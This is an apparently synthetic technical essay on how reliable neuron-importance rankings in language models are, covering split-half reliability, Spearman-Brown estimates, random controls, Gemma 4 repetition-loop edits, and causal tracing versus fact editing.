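Suppose 20 of a layer's 1,000 neurons matter a lot and the rest hardly matter. On both halves of the data, those 20 take the top 20 places in the same order, but noise determines the order of the other 980, so the rank correlation over the whole layer averages only 0.059.

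Suppose the two halves give the same order, except that the neurons in places 1 to 20 swap with those in places 21 to 40. The rank correlation is 0.9999, but the top-20 lists share no neurons.

A ranking whose top neurons are stable is enough for finding a small circuit, but pruning needs the ranking to be accurate near the cut-off, which may be far down the list.

### Single neurons and groups of neurons

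Mishra's split-half correlation for single neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters was also 0.059. The score was the change in the model's loss on the tokens of its written reasoning, for school maths problems, when neurons were missing. Larger groups gave more reliable scores:

| Neurons per group | Split-half rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
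| 100 | 0.781 |

For groups of more than 100 neurons, the correlation stayed above 0.8. Mishra concludes that researchers should score groups of about 100 neurons or more, or larger units such as attention heads.

The value for groups of three is odd, because two measurements of the same thing shouldn't correlate negatively. It suggests that the correlations are imprecise. With 50 groups, for example, unrelated scores would give a correlation between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of cases.

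The main difficulty is that single neurons have tiny effects. Removing a neuron changed the loss by a median of 0.000024. The model ran in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. To find the measurement floor, Mishra made a sham change about as large as a rounding error, which moved the loss by 0.0001, about four times the median effect.

But the neurons at the top of the ranking clearly matter. Removing the top 1% together (about 2,500 neurons) raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups of up to 10% of the neurons raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. This resembles the result for the layer of 1,000 neurons, where the ranking is reliable for identifying the important group but not for ordering the other neurons.

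Mishra also tried to isolate neurons that matter specifically for reasoning, by subtracting each neuron's importance on comparable text without reasoning. Removing the top 1% of neurons by this score raised the loss by only 0.42. For attention heads, the reasoning-specific rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other about as much as they differed from the ordinary ranking. Subtraction tends to make a ranking less reliable because it removes the signal the two scores share but keeps the noise from both.

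### How much data a reliable ranking needs

A correlation of 0.059 between two halves means, roughly, that 5.9% of the variance in the scores is signal and 94.1% is noise. Averaging over m times as much data leaves the signal unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by m. The reliability r then becomes

r(m) = m r / (1 + (m − 1) r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With m = 2, it estimates the reliability of a ranking computed from both halves together, which here is 2 × 0.059 / 1.059 = 0.11. Solving for m gives the amount of data needed to reach a target reliability R:

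m = R (1 − r) / (r (1 − R))

A target of 0.8 gives 0.8 × 0.941 / (0.059 × 0.2) = 63.8, so each ranking would need about 64 times as much data as one half contains, or 32 times the whole dataset. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes.

In the experiments on attention heads, Mishra used 128 correct solutions at a time. If the neuron experiment used the same number, each half had 64 solutions, so 64 times as many would be about 4,100. That is manageable, but the calculation assumes the errors are independent and average out.

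Adding problems may not reduce the noise from rounding errors. Reliability improves with group size, which suggests that rounding errors cause much of the noise. If the effects of the neurons in a group simply added up, and the rounding error stayed the same size however many neurons a run removed, the Spearman-Brown formula would apply with group size in place of m. It would predict a reliability of 0.65 for groups of 30 and 0.86 for groups of 100, higher than the 0.367 and 0.781 that Mishra found. Noise from the choice of maths problems would grow along with the group's effect, so grouping wouldn't improve reliability. Repeating the test with more precise numbers might therefore improve the single-neuron scores more than adding problems would.

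### What noise does to comparisons between methods

Low reliability also limits how well a ranking can agree with any other ranking. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the usual formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Suppose mutual information has a reliability of 0.99 and single-neuron ablation has one of 0.059. Even if the true rankings were identical, the observed correlation would be only about 0.24. A weak correlation between information and ablation in a language model is therefore poor evidence that they disagree, unless the researcher has also measured how well each score agrees with itself.

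*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) shows how much the two reliabilities can differ. For every attention head in three small language models, Basavaraj and Kumar measured how closely the head's output at a token aligned with that token's value vector, the information the head can pass on from the token. They then removed the aligned part and recorded the change in loss. Each half of the data had 64 documents.

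| Model | Split-half correlation, alignment | Split-half correlation, effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.994 | 0.419 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.991 | 0.531 |

Alignment is a property of the activations and hardly changes with the documents, but the effect on the loss is small and noisy. In Pythia-160M, the correlation between alignment and effect was 0.149, or 0.231 after dividing by the noise factor. Basavaraj and Kumar use the adjusted figure only as a diagnostic, because it doesn't replace a better measurement. They treat effects with a reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable and advise against taking a low correlation in such cases as a lack of relation. The reliability for single neurons was 0.059, far below that limit.

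Reliability can also be high because part of what determines the ranking doesn't vary. For instance, Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.817 between images of the same class, which partly reflects the classifier's fixed weights.

### Whether single-neuron effects cancel

Mishra attributes the failure of single-neuron scores to cancellation, in which some neurons raise the loss and others lower it, so their effects offset one another. The evidence comes from 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing a whole group raised the loss for 45 of them, but the sum of the 100 neurons' separate effects was negative for all 50. The median group effect was about a tenth the size of the sum.

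These results suggest that a group's effect isn't the sum of its neurons' separate effects, which could happen if the neurons interact. The results don't establish that positive and negative effects cancel. If the separate effects offset one another, their sum should be small, but the sums are much larger than the group effects.

Even this weaker claim depends on sums of 100 numbers that are mostly below the measurement floor. Independent random errors would make some sums too high and others too low, so they probably don't explain why all 50 are negative. An error shared by all the neurons could. Each ablation effect is the difference between a damaged run and the same intact run, so any error in the intact run enters all 100 effects with the same sign. An error of 0.00001, a tenth of the floor, would shift the sum by 0.001 but the group effect by only 0.00001.

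It is also unclear how much of the neuron analysis uses real ablations. Mishra describes the effects as resulting from ablating neurons, but in the limitations section gives attribution patching as the method for neurons. Those estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true ablation effects, too low to pass the study's own validation test, so Mishra draws conclusions only about groups. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that gradient estimates can also share an error.

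The neuron results also come from one model family and one kind of task. They are good evidence that this procedure can't rank typical single neurons in this model, but not that single neurons in general lack reproducible effects.

### Drawing new samples for the same network

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, found a more stable set of neurons in two protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. The models had to fill in a hidden amino acid in a protein where one segment occurs twice, sometimes with small differences. They could copy the answer from the other occurrence.

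The researchers drew five random samples of proteins and scored the neurons on each with integrated gradients. They kept enough top-scoring neurons per layer to preserve about 80% of the model's performance. (They call the samples seeds, but they didn't retrain the models.) They then counted the units that appeared in at least four of the five resulting circuits:

| Model | Neurons in at least four circuits | Neurons in any circuit | Attention heads in at least four circuits | Attention heads in any circuit |
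|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | 3,394 | 9,461 | 149 | 180 |
| ESM-C | 3,510 | 19,233 | 102 | 124 |

In ESM-3, 36% of the neurons recurred, compared with 83% of the heads. The figure for neurons sounds low partly because it is a percentage of all the neurons that appeared on at least one list. Each list held about 2.8% of the neurons in each layer, or roughly 5,000 in total, so the recurring neurons would fill well over half of a typical list. If the five lists were random, fewer than one neuron would be expected to recur by the same standard.

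The recurring neurons were mostly those with the highest importance scores; in ESM-3, the two sets overlapped by 84%. Pomerants and colleagues attribute the variation among the rest to keeping a fixed percentage of neurons in each layer and to neurons that matter only for particular proteins. They sensibly restricted their later analysis to the recurring neurons.

Stability under resampling also depends on the model. *Judge Circuits* measures it as overlap in the top 100 connections of circuits for several language tasks, where chance overlap is below 7%. The Qwen models had high overlap on every task. Gemma-3-27B had lower overlap than the smaller Gemma-3-12B on two of the tasks, so a larger model doesn't necessarily give more stable scores.

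### Changing the prompts

Recomputing the ranking on new prompts of the same kind tests whether the dataset was large enough. Recomputing it on prompts with different wording or a different counterfactual tests whether the ranking holds for the task in general or only for one way of posing it.

Pomerants and colleagues changed the counterfactual, the altered protein whose activations they used as replacement values. Their main version replaces each amino acid in one copy of the repeated segment with a similar one, while the alternative shuffles the copy. Of the neurons found with the main version, 83.3% were also found with the alternative. The share was 73.5% among neurons that matched biological concepts, such as groups of similar amino acids. These neurons were important to check because a counterfactual based on similar amino acids might have favoured them.

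Other results are less encouraging. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effect of every connection between components in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The effects varied widely between prompts built from the same templates, so the instability doesn't come only from gradient approximations. The approximations add further error, and when a circuit is chosen with a cut-off, a small change in a score can change which connections are included.

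Méloux and colleagues also repeated the whole circuit search on 100 resampled datasets, on paraphrased prompts and with different counterfactuals, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Nearly every source of variation produced substantially different circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how much the circuit changes.

Some of this variation may be real. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits for what looks like a single task. Pooling the templates averages over several mechanisms, so the result depends on the sample's mix of templates. Within single templates, the study's own scoring method produced circuits that overlapped across resampled datasets at least as much as those from the usual integrated-gradients method, and often more. The two methods'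 circuits were about equally faithful to the model, so the extra stability didn't come from choosing irrelevant connections.

Low agreement between prompt templates can mean either that the scores are noisy or that the model uses different neurons for different templates. Splitting each template's data in half and ranking the neurons on each half helps distinguish the two. If the halves agree for every template but the templates disagree with one another, the model probably uses different neurons. The knowledge neurons that Chen and colleagues found for different wordings of the same fact may be an example.

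### Changing what the score measures

The largest practical cost of an unstable choice appears in Mishra's comparison of answer tokens with reasoning tokens for pruning attention heads. For each model, the study removed about as many heads as it takes to halve accuracy:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy advantage of scoring reasoning tokens (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
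| Ordinary chat model, 1.5 billion | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| Reasoning model, 7 billion | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Ordinary chat model, 7 billion | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The advantage was positive for all five data samples in both smaller models. The larger models had only three samples each, and the results varied too much to show whether there was an advantage. For the larger reasoning model, the three differences were −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points.

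The answer-token ranking failed even though its top was stable. In the smaller reasoning model, one head received 97% of the total importance. It came first in all five samples, with a score 113 times that of the runner-up, and it also came first when Mishra scored the reasoning tokens. But pruning depends on the order of the other 335 heads, which was close to arbitrary. Across the four models, the rank correlation between the answer-token and reasoning-token rankings was 0.12 to 0.35.

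Mishra also scored the final answer with the reasoning removed from the prompt, so that the model couldn't copy the answer from its own text. In the smaller models, that ranking did about as badly, 27.6 and 35.9 points below the one based on reasoning tokens, so the tokens' position doesn't fully explain the gap. Pruning by weight size reduced accuracy to nearly zero in all four models, which suggests that the reasoning-token ranking doesn't simply pick out heads with large weights.

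Perplexity would have been a poor measure of the damage. In the larger chat model, the answer-token ranking gave lower accuracy on the problems but a better average loss on the reasoning tokens, so a researcher who checked only the loss would have preferred it.

### Changing the formula

The top of a neuron ranking can be much more stable when only the formula changes and the output stays the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Pythia-1B, a language model with 131,072 MLP neurons. Their prompts came in pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and the output was the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one.

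They scored the neurons with RelP, using each neuron's activation multiplied by its gradient. They also blocked the gradient from passing through other MLPs, so a neuron got no credit for effects that depend on later MLPs. To check these choices, they compared the ranking with three others:

| Change to the method | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the difference from the paired prompt in place of the activation | 50, in the same order | 944 |
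| Include effects that pass through later MLPs | 42 | 356 |
| Use integrated gradients | 44 | Not reported |

When effects through later MLPs were included, 84% of the top 50 neurons stayed in the top 50, but only 35% of the top 1,024 stayed in the top 1,024. That is still far more overlap than chance, since two random lists of 1,024 neurons would share about eight. Blocking the gradient through later MLPs undervalues neurons that act through them, while allowing it credits the same effect both to a neuron and to the later neurons that pass it on.

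The researchers also compared what the two lists do, using two measures. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when the neurons take their average activations. Sufficiency measures how far the preference shifts towards the other verb form when the neurons take their activations from the paired prompt. They included the relevant attention heads along with the neurons:

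| | Effects through later MLPs blocked | Effects through later MLPs included |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,024, necessity | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Top 1,024, sufficiency | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| Top 16, share of the neurons' necessity | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| Top 16, share of the neurons' sufficiency | 64.6% | 66.3% |

The lists of 1,024 neurons work almost equally well, although they share only about a third of their neurons. Presumably the most important neurons are on both lists, and the remaining places go to neurons that matter little. The conclusion that a few neurons carry much of the signal is therefore more stable than the ranking.

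Yao and colleagues' final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Its necessity was 78% and its sufficiency 83%, with similar values (73% and 82%) on sentences from Wikipedia. All 18 neurons are in the top 35 under both versions of RelP and under integrated gradients. This overlap is partly by design, because the team used RelP to find candidates, added some by hand and then pruned the list from 21 to 18. But selection doesn't fully explain it, since the other two rankings could have placed these neurons much lower.

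In 2023, two researchers patched the neurons in one layer of GPT-2 Large and found one that makes the model predict "an". In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) scored the same layer's neurons by how much changing each one alters the layer's derivatives, and the "an" neuron ranked at about the 99.8th percentile. This result covers only one neuron on one prompt, but it shows that a neuron with a strong effect can rank highly under quite different scores.

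Agreement between methods also depends on how good they are. The disagreement about MLP blocks in *Matryoshka Attribution* comes from the weaker gradient methods. Arora and colleagues found that the stronger methods, including exact patching and the learned masks, rank components similarly. A low correlation between two scores may therefore mean only that one of the methods is weak.

### Retraining the network

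Retraining is the hardest check to interpret, because neuron 115 in one network need not correspond to neuron 115 in another. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the numbering is arbitrary. The researcher has to work out which neurons correspond before comparing their importance scores.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) took five GPT-2 models trained on the same data from different seeds and ran them on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most with its own.

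With tens of thousands of candidates, some neurons will match fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons at random, and subtracted the best correlation among the mixtures from the original best correlation. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and its best random mixture has 0.2, the excess is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess, averaged over the four other models, was above 0.5.

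Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2%. Most neurons that matched well in one model also matched well in the others. They tended to be inactive most of the time but strongly active on a recognisable kind of input, such as medical text or a token that follows a comma.

These figures measure whether a neuron responds to the same inputs, not whether it is equally important. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have large weights, which suggests they may be important because training penalised large weights. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested their importance by ablation in five copies of GPT-2 small. About 5.7% of neurons were universal three quarters of the way through training. The share depends heavily on the threshold, falling from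 11.3% at an excess of 0.4 to 2.4% at 0.6. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, but setting all the others to zero reportedly had little effect. This would mean that GPT-2 small works almost normally without 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe, so the control group may have been smaller than the description suggests. Much of the universal neurons' effect also came from those in the first layer, so a fair comparison would zero as many other neurons in each layer as there are universal ones.

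Yao and colleagues examined importance after retraining more directly by studying the agreement circuits in ten copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. They counted how many top-ranked neurons at the subject's position it took to reach 50% necessity and sufficiency. The final number ranged from 6 to 58, excluding two copies whose training had gone wrong. The most important attention head also differed between copies, although it was always in the last third of the network.

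Within one training run, the neurons were much more consistent. In Pythia-1B, the circuit had 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 20 of them were also among the 41 neurons in the circuit at step 50,000. In the two copies with training problems, almost none of the earlier neurons remained at the end, even though one of these copies could still choose the right verb. A model can therefore keep a behaviour while the neurons that produce it change.

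Retrained networks can also differ in behaviour. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. During training, the models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged. The larger models' predictions later converged again, but the smaller models' did not. Predictions agreed more for frequent words and function words than for rare words. When two networks produce different neuron rankings for a set of inputs, the researcher should therefore first check that the networks make the same predictions on those inputs.

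A neuron ranking that changes when the network is retrained can still be useful to somebody who wants to edit or audit one particular model and needs to know which neurons matter in it. Retraining is essential when the claim is about networks in general, such as the claim that language models use a few dedicated neurons for grammatical agreement.

### Why some rankings are stable

The studies that found stable neurons differ from Mishra's single-neuron test in both what they measured and how they compared the results:

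| | Mishra | Yao and colleagues | Pomerants and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Average loss over written reasoning | Preference between two verb forms | Log-probability of one hidden amino acid |
| Inputs | Varied maths problems | Sentence pairs from one template | Proteins with a repeated segment |
| What changed | The half of the data | The formula | The sample of proteins |
| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top neurons | Recurrence among selected neurons |

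A neuron's effect is easier to measure on a narrow output. Suppose a neuron changes the loss by 0.01 on one token of a 400-token solution and has no effect on the others. Its average effect is 0.000025, almost exactly the median Mishra found and well below the floor. Scoring only that token gives an effect 100 times the floor. Matched pairs of prompts also help, because the two prompts in a pair share most of what varies between sentences.

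The stability of a ranking depends as much on the gaps between scores as on their size. Suppose five neurons have true scores of 5, 4, 3, 0.02 and 0.01, and each measurement is off by about 0.1. The first three will keep their places almost every time, while the last two will swap places nearly half the time. So a top-three list is stable but a top-four list isn't, even though all the scores are equally precise. This is probably why the two versions of RelP agree far less on the top 1,024 than on the top 50.

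None of the three studies reports both a full rank correlation and the overlap of the top neurons for the same scores, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the task and how much from the way the rankings were compared. Mishra's top neurons might well recur on the other half of the data, and the agreement scores might have a low rank correlation over all 131,072 neurons. The researchers could compute both measures without new runs if they kept the scores for each example.

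A researcher can use the data to decide how many neurons to list. This involves resampling the examples many times, counting how often each neuron makes the list, and ending the list where neurons stop appearing consistently. In the agreement circuit, three scoring methods support claims about the 18 neurons, while a claim about the neuron ranked 600th would depend on whether the gradient passed through later MLPs.

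## Testing a claim about the network with controlled interventions

A ranking that repeats on new data gives the researcher a reliable list of neurons. It's a separate question what the list shows about the network. The same list can appear in claims of very different strength, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| These neurons are candidates | Direct tests confirm more of them than of a random list |
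| Editing them changes the behaviour | The edit works on held-out inputs, works better than the same edit to matched random neurons, and does little harm to other tasks |
| The behaviour depends on them | Removing them breaks the behaviour (necessity), and they preserve it when the neurons around them are gone (sufficiency) |
| This neuron represents X | It responds to X in all its forms but not to things that resemble X, and changing it changes what the network does with X |

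*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims like these using a three-rung ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, such as whether some activations predict that a model will refuse a request. The middle rung is intervention, such as whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung is the counterfactual, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular request that it granted. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Mutual information and probe weights are evidence of association, while ablation is evidence from intervention. Even a successful intervention shows only that changing this part of the network affects refusals under the tested conditions. Changing other parts might also affect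 refusals, and the effect might not occur with new kinds of request.

### Stating the hypothesis first

Many claims about neurons are too vague to falsify. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) shows how to make one more testable in stages. The first version, "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", can't be falsified because "foundation" is undefined. The second predicts that the network contains selective neurons. This could be false, but finding such neurons wouldn't show that the network needs them. The third predicts that ablating selective neurons lowers test accuracy.

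Controlled interventions are strongest when researchers predict where the damage will occur and how large it will be, and compare this with the prediction of a rival hypothesis. For example, if single selective neurons are necessary, ablating neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, silencing a curve-selective combination should do more damage than ablating the single neurons.

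Writing the prediction down also makes it clear when an experiment can't test it. Ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective neurons, so the same two researchers discouraged selectivity during training.

Making the prediction before the test is very important for neuron rankings, because the researcher can choose among many layers, cut-offs and kinds of edit. The best of a hundred edits will look good on the inputs used to choose it, even if all hundred are equally useless.

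### Matching the random neurons

A random control should apply the same operation to the same number of neurons in the same layers as the selected set. Sometimes it also needs to match the size of the weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sets 1,000 individual weights to zero. For its control, it sorts the weights of each matrix into ten groups by absolute size, then zeroes a random weight from the same matrix and group in place of each targeted one. A control for neurons can match activation instead of weight size, as in the study of audio-language models that judge cognitive impairment.

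The absolute effect of the random interventions also matters. *Prune to Probe* (2026) discards any case in which random interventions change the output substantially, even if the targeted one changes it much more. In such cases, the model may be sensitive to any disturbance.

Another option is to count how many random neurons must be removed to do the same damage. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* found that removing a few keystone neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy to zero on all four of the paper's benchmarks. Removing neurons at random had the same effect only when nearly 10% of all neurons were removed.

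### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons, used the ranking to make an edit, and then ran matched controls. They studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which tend to get stuck in loops when they write long lists. In one case E2B, the smallest model, was asked to list the 88 constellations. It got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. In other loops, the model repeats a short phrase until it runs out of tokens.

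A program flagged a text as a loop if it ended in at least three repeats of the same 5 to 40 tokens or had at least four identical list entries in a row. On 81 texts that people had also judged, 88% of the texts it flagged were real loops, and it caught 82% of the real loops.

The search for an edit had four steps:

1. Record one text in which the model loops.
2. Set the attention or MLP output of each layer to zero in turn, and measure the change in the probability of the next token in the loop. This suggests candidate layers.
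3. Score every neuron in a candidate layer by gradient times activation.
4. Edit the top-ranked neurons in various ways, generate complete texts, and choose a small edit that reduces loops without lowering benchmark scores much.

The score in step 3 is

score = −Σ a × ∂ log p(loop token) / ∂a

where a is the neuron's activation and the sum runs over positions in the text. A negative score means that silencing the neuron should make the loop token less likely, so the neuron supports the loop. The edits permanently multiply a neuron's output weights by a constant, which is 0 to silence the neuron, negative to reverse its effect, or above 1 to amplify it.

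The 26B model uses experts, as DeepSeek V2 Lite does, so the team ranked and silenced those instead of neurons. For the final test they fixed the edits, then used new random seeds and six prompts that had played no part in the search:

| Model | Edit | Loops in the search texts (of 128) | Loops in the held-out texts (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Reverse 1 neuron | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | Reverse 1 neuron, amplify another | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
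| E4B | Silence 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | Silence 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | Silence 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

The number of loops in 384 held-out texts fell from 46 to 12 when the two-neuron edit for E2B is included. Of the 34 loops that disappeared, 26 were in E4B and 31B.

The single-neuron edit, which gives the paper its title, did much worse on held-out texts than in the search. It removed five of the six loops but created three new ones, and the number of texts that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81 of 96.

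The held-out test is also limited because its 384 texts came from only six prompts, four of which were rewordings of prompts from the search. Every loop occurred on these four. The other two prompts set new tasks, listing the US states and the chemical elements, but produced no loops with or without the edits, so they can't show whether the edits work on new tasks. When Lazaridis and colleagues resampled the prompts as well as the texts, the average reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. The interval for each model separately included zero.

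### What the random edits did

For every model, the team also made five random edits with the same operations on equally many units in the same layers. They tested each edit with the model's written reasoning ("thinking") switched on and off:

| Model | Thinking | Loops, no edit (of 48) | Loops, selected edit | Loops, average random edit | Random edits that did at least as well as the selected one |
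|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | On | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 of 5 |
| E2B | Off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 of 5 |
| E4B | On | 9 | 2 | 6.4 | 0 of 5 |
| E4B | Off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 | 0 of 5 |
| 31B | On | 13 | 3 | 8.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 31B | Off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 of 5 |
| 26B | On | 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 of 5 |
| 26B | Off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 of 5 |

The selected edit beat all five random ones in four of the eight settings. An edit no better than random would do this in about one setting in six, so luck alone would produce one or two of these results. The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the selected edit beat all five in both modes. In two other settings the unedited model didn't loop, so no edit could have helped.

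Random edits also reduced loops. In 31B with thinking on, all five random edits lowered the count from the original 13 to between 5 and 11. In 26B with thinking on, silencing three random experts worked almost as well as silencing the chosen ones. Without the random edits for comparison, the reduction would have seemed specific to the chosen experts, although silencing nearly any three experts could have produced it.

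The controls also help identify what causes side effects. With thinking on, the two-neuron edit lowered the number of E2B's texts that ended naturally from 44 to 33 of 48, and E2B's lists had about 13 fewer distinct entries on average. After random edits, about 42 of 48 texts ended naturally, so the harm comes from the chosen neurons. On three general benchmarks with 500 questions each, none of the four models got detectably worse, but the margins of error were mostly around 5 points, so the tests could have missed a small loss.

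Fewer loops don't guarantee better answers. When the two larger models were allowed more tokens, they often stopped repeating themselves exactly but endlessly corrected themselves about facts they couldn't recall. Lazaridis and colleagues also edited 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another family. The edit removed the repetition from 111 of 181 looping texts, but 54 of those 111 still ran to the token limit.

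### A working edit from an unstable ranking

The neuron ranking used for these edits barely repeats from loop to loop. The team recorded six loops each in E4B and 31B and ranked the edited layer's neurons separately for each loop. Between loops on the same prompt, the average rank correlation was 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in 31B, and the top-100 lists overlapped by 0.10 and 0.21, respectively. These overlaps are low, but random lists would overlap by only about 0.01 or less, so the top of the ranking is somewhat repeatable.

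The choice of layer was no more stable. The edited layer did not have the strongest ablation effect in any of the 12 recordings. In E2B, even on the recording used for the search, ablation had the strongest effect in layers 13 to 15, while the edits that worked best were in layers 10 and 12. Ablating a layer on a finished loop shows where the model produces the next repeated token. To prevent a loop, an edit has to change the text before the loop is established, which may require a different layer.

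An unstable ranking of neurons can still lead to a working edit, because it is used only to pick candidates, which are then tested on complete texts. Suppose that editing any one of 300 neurons in a layer of 10,000 can break a loop. Two rankings, computed from different loops, each place a separate random 30 of those 300 neurons in their top 100. The two lists share only about three useful neurons, but testing every neuron on either list finds 30 working edits, compared with about three for 100 neurons chosen at random.

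In this example, a researcher edits one neuron, but any of 300 would have worked. The edit is real and useful, but it doesn't reveal which neurons produce the loop. The search in 31B hints at such alternatives. Silencing 1,000 neurons ranked on two prompts together left 1 loop in 64 texts, and silencing the neurons from separate lists for the two prompts, combined, left none. Silencing only neurons that ranked highly on both prompts left 9 to 11 loops, compared with 13 originally. Lazaridis and colleagues infer that different prompts lead into different loops, which different neurons sustain. That may be right, but the shared lists seem to have had at most 33 neurons, so silencing fewer neurons could also explain the difference.

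The result also depends on the kind of edit. Silencing the three neurons in E2B's layer 10 that most supported the loop left 4 loops in 128 texts, while reversing a single neuron left none. A reversed neuron pushes against the loop whenever it would normally have pushed for it, so it can outweigh other neurons that still support the loop. Eliminating the loops by reversing a neuron therefore shows that its output can counteract the loop, but not that the loop depended on it.

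### Locating a fact and editing it

The same gap between finding and editing appears with facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared two measurements for 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

The first measurement, causal tracing, is used to look for the layers that carry a fact. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which in one example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one and measures how much of the probability returns. The second measurement is how well ROME, which edits a whole MLP weight matrix, can insert a false answer at a given layer.

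Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed, although one would expect edits to work best where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

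This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible change at every tested layer but the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

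An edit in one layer may override what the model has gathered in others. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was in the edited layer. Tracing could still be valid, because it tests something different from editing.

The relation between tracing effects and editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98), but the relation was much weaker in Dream (0.33).

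Even a random control can mislead if the edit is weak. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines attention heads thought to encode truthfulness. The usual rule-of-thumb edit steered the model far better when applied to those heads than to 16 random ones. When the paper searched for the best edit in each case, the random heads often did just as well. The earlier gap showed that the rule of thumb suited the chosen heads, not that truthfulness was located there.

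### Whether the behaviour depends on the neurons

To show that a network depends on particular neurons, a researcher has to rule out that other neurons could do the same job. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This shows that the group matters, but not whether each of the 18 neurons does.

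*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested similar groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the 12 activations at the last token with their values from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Across three models, this made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

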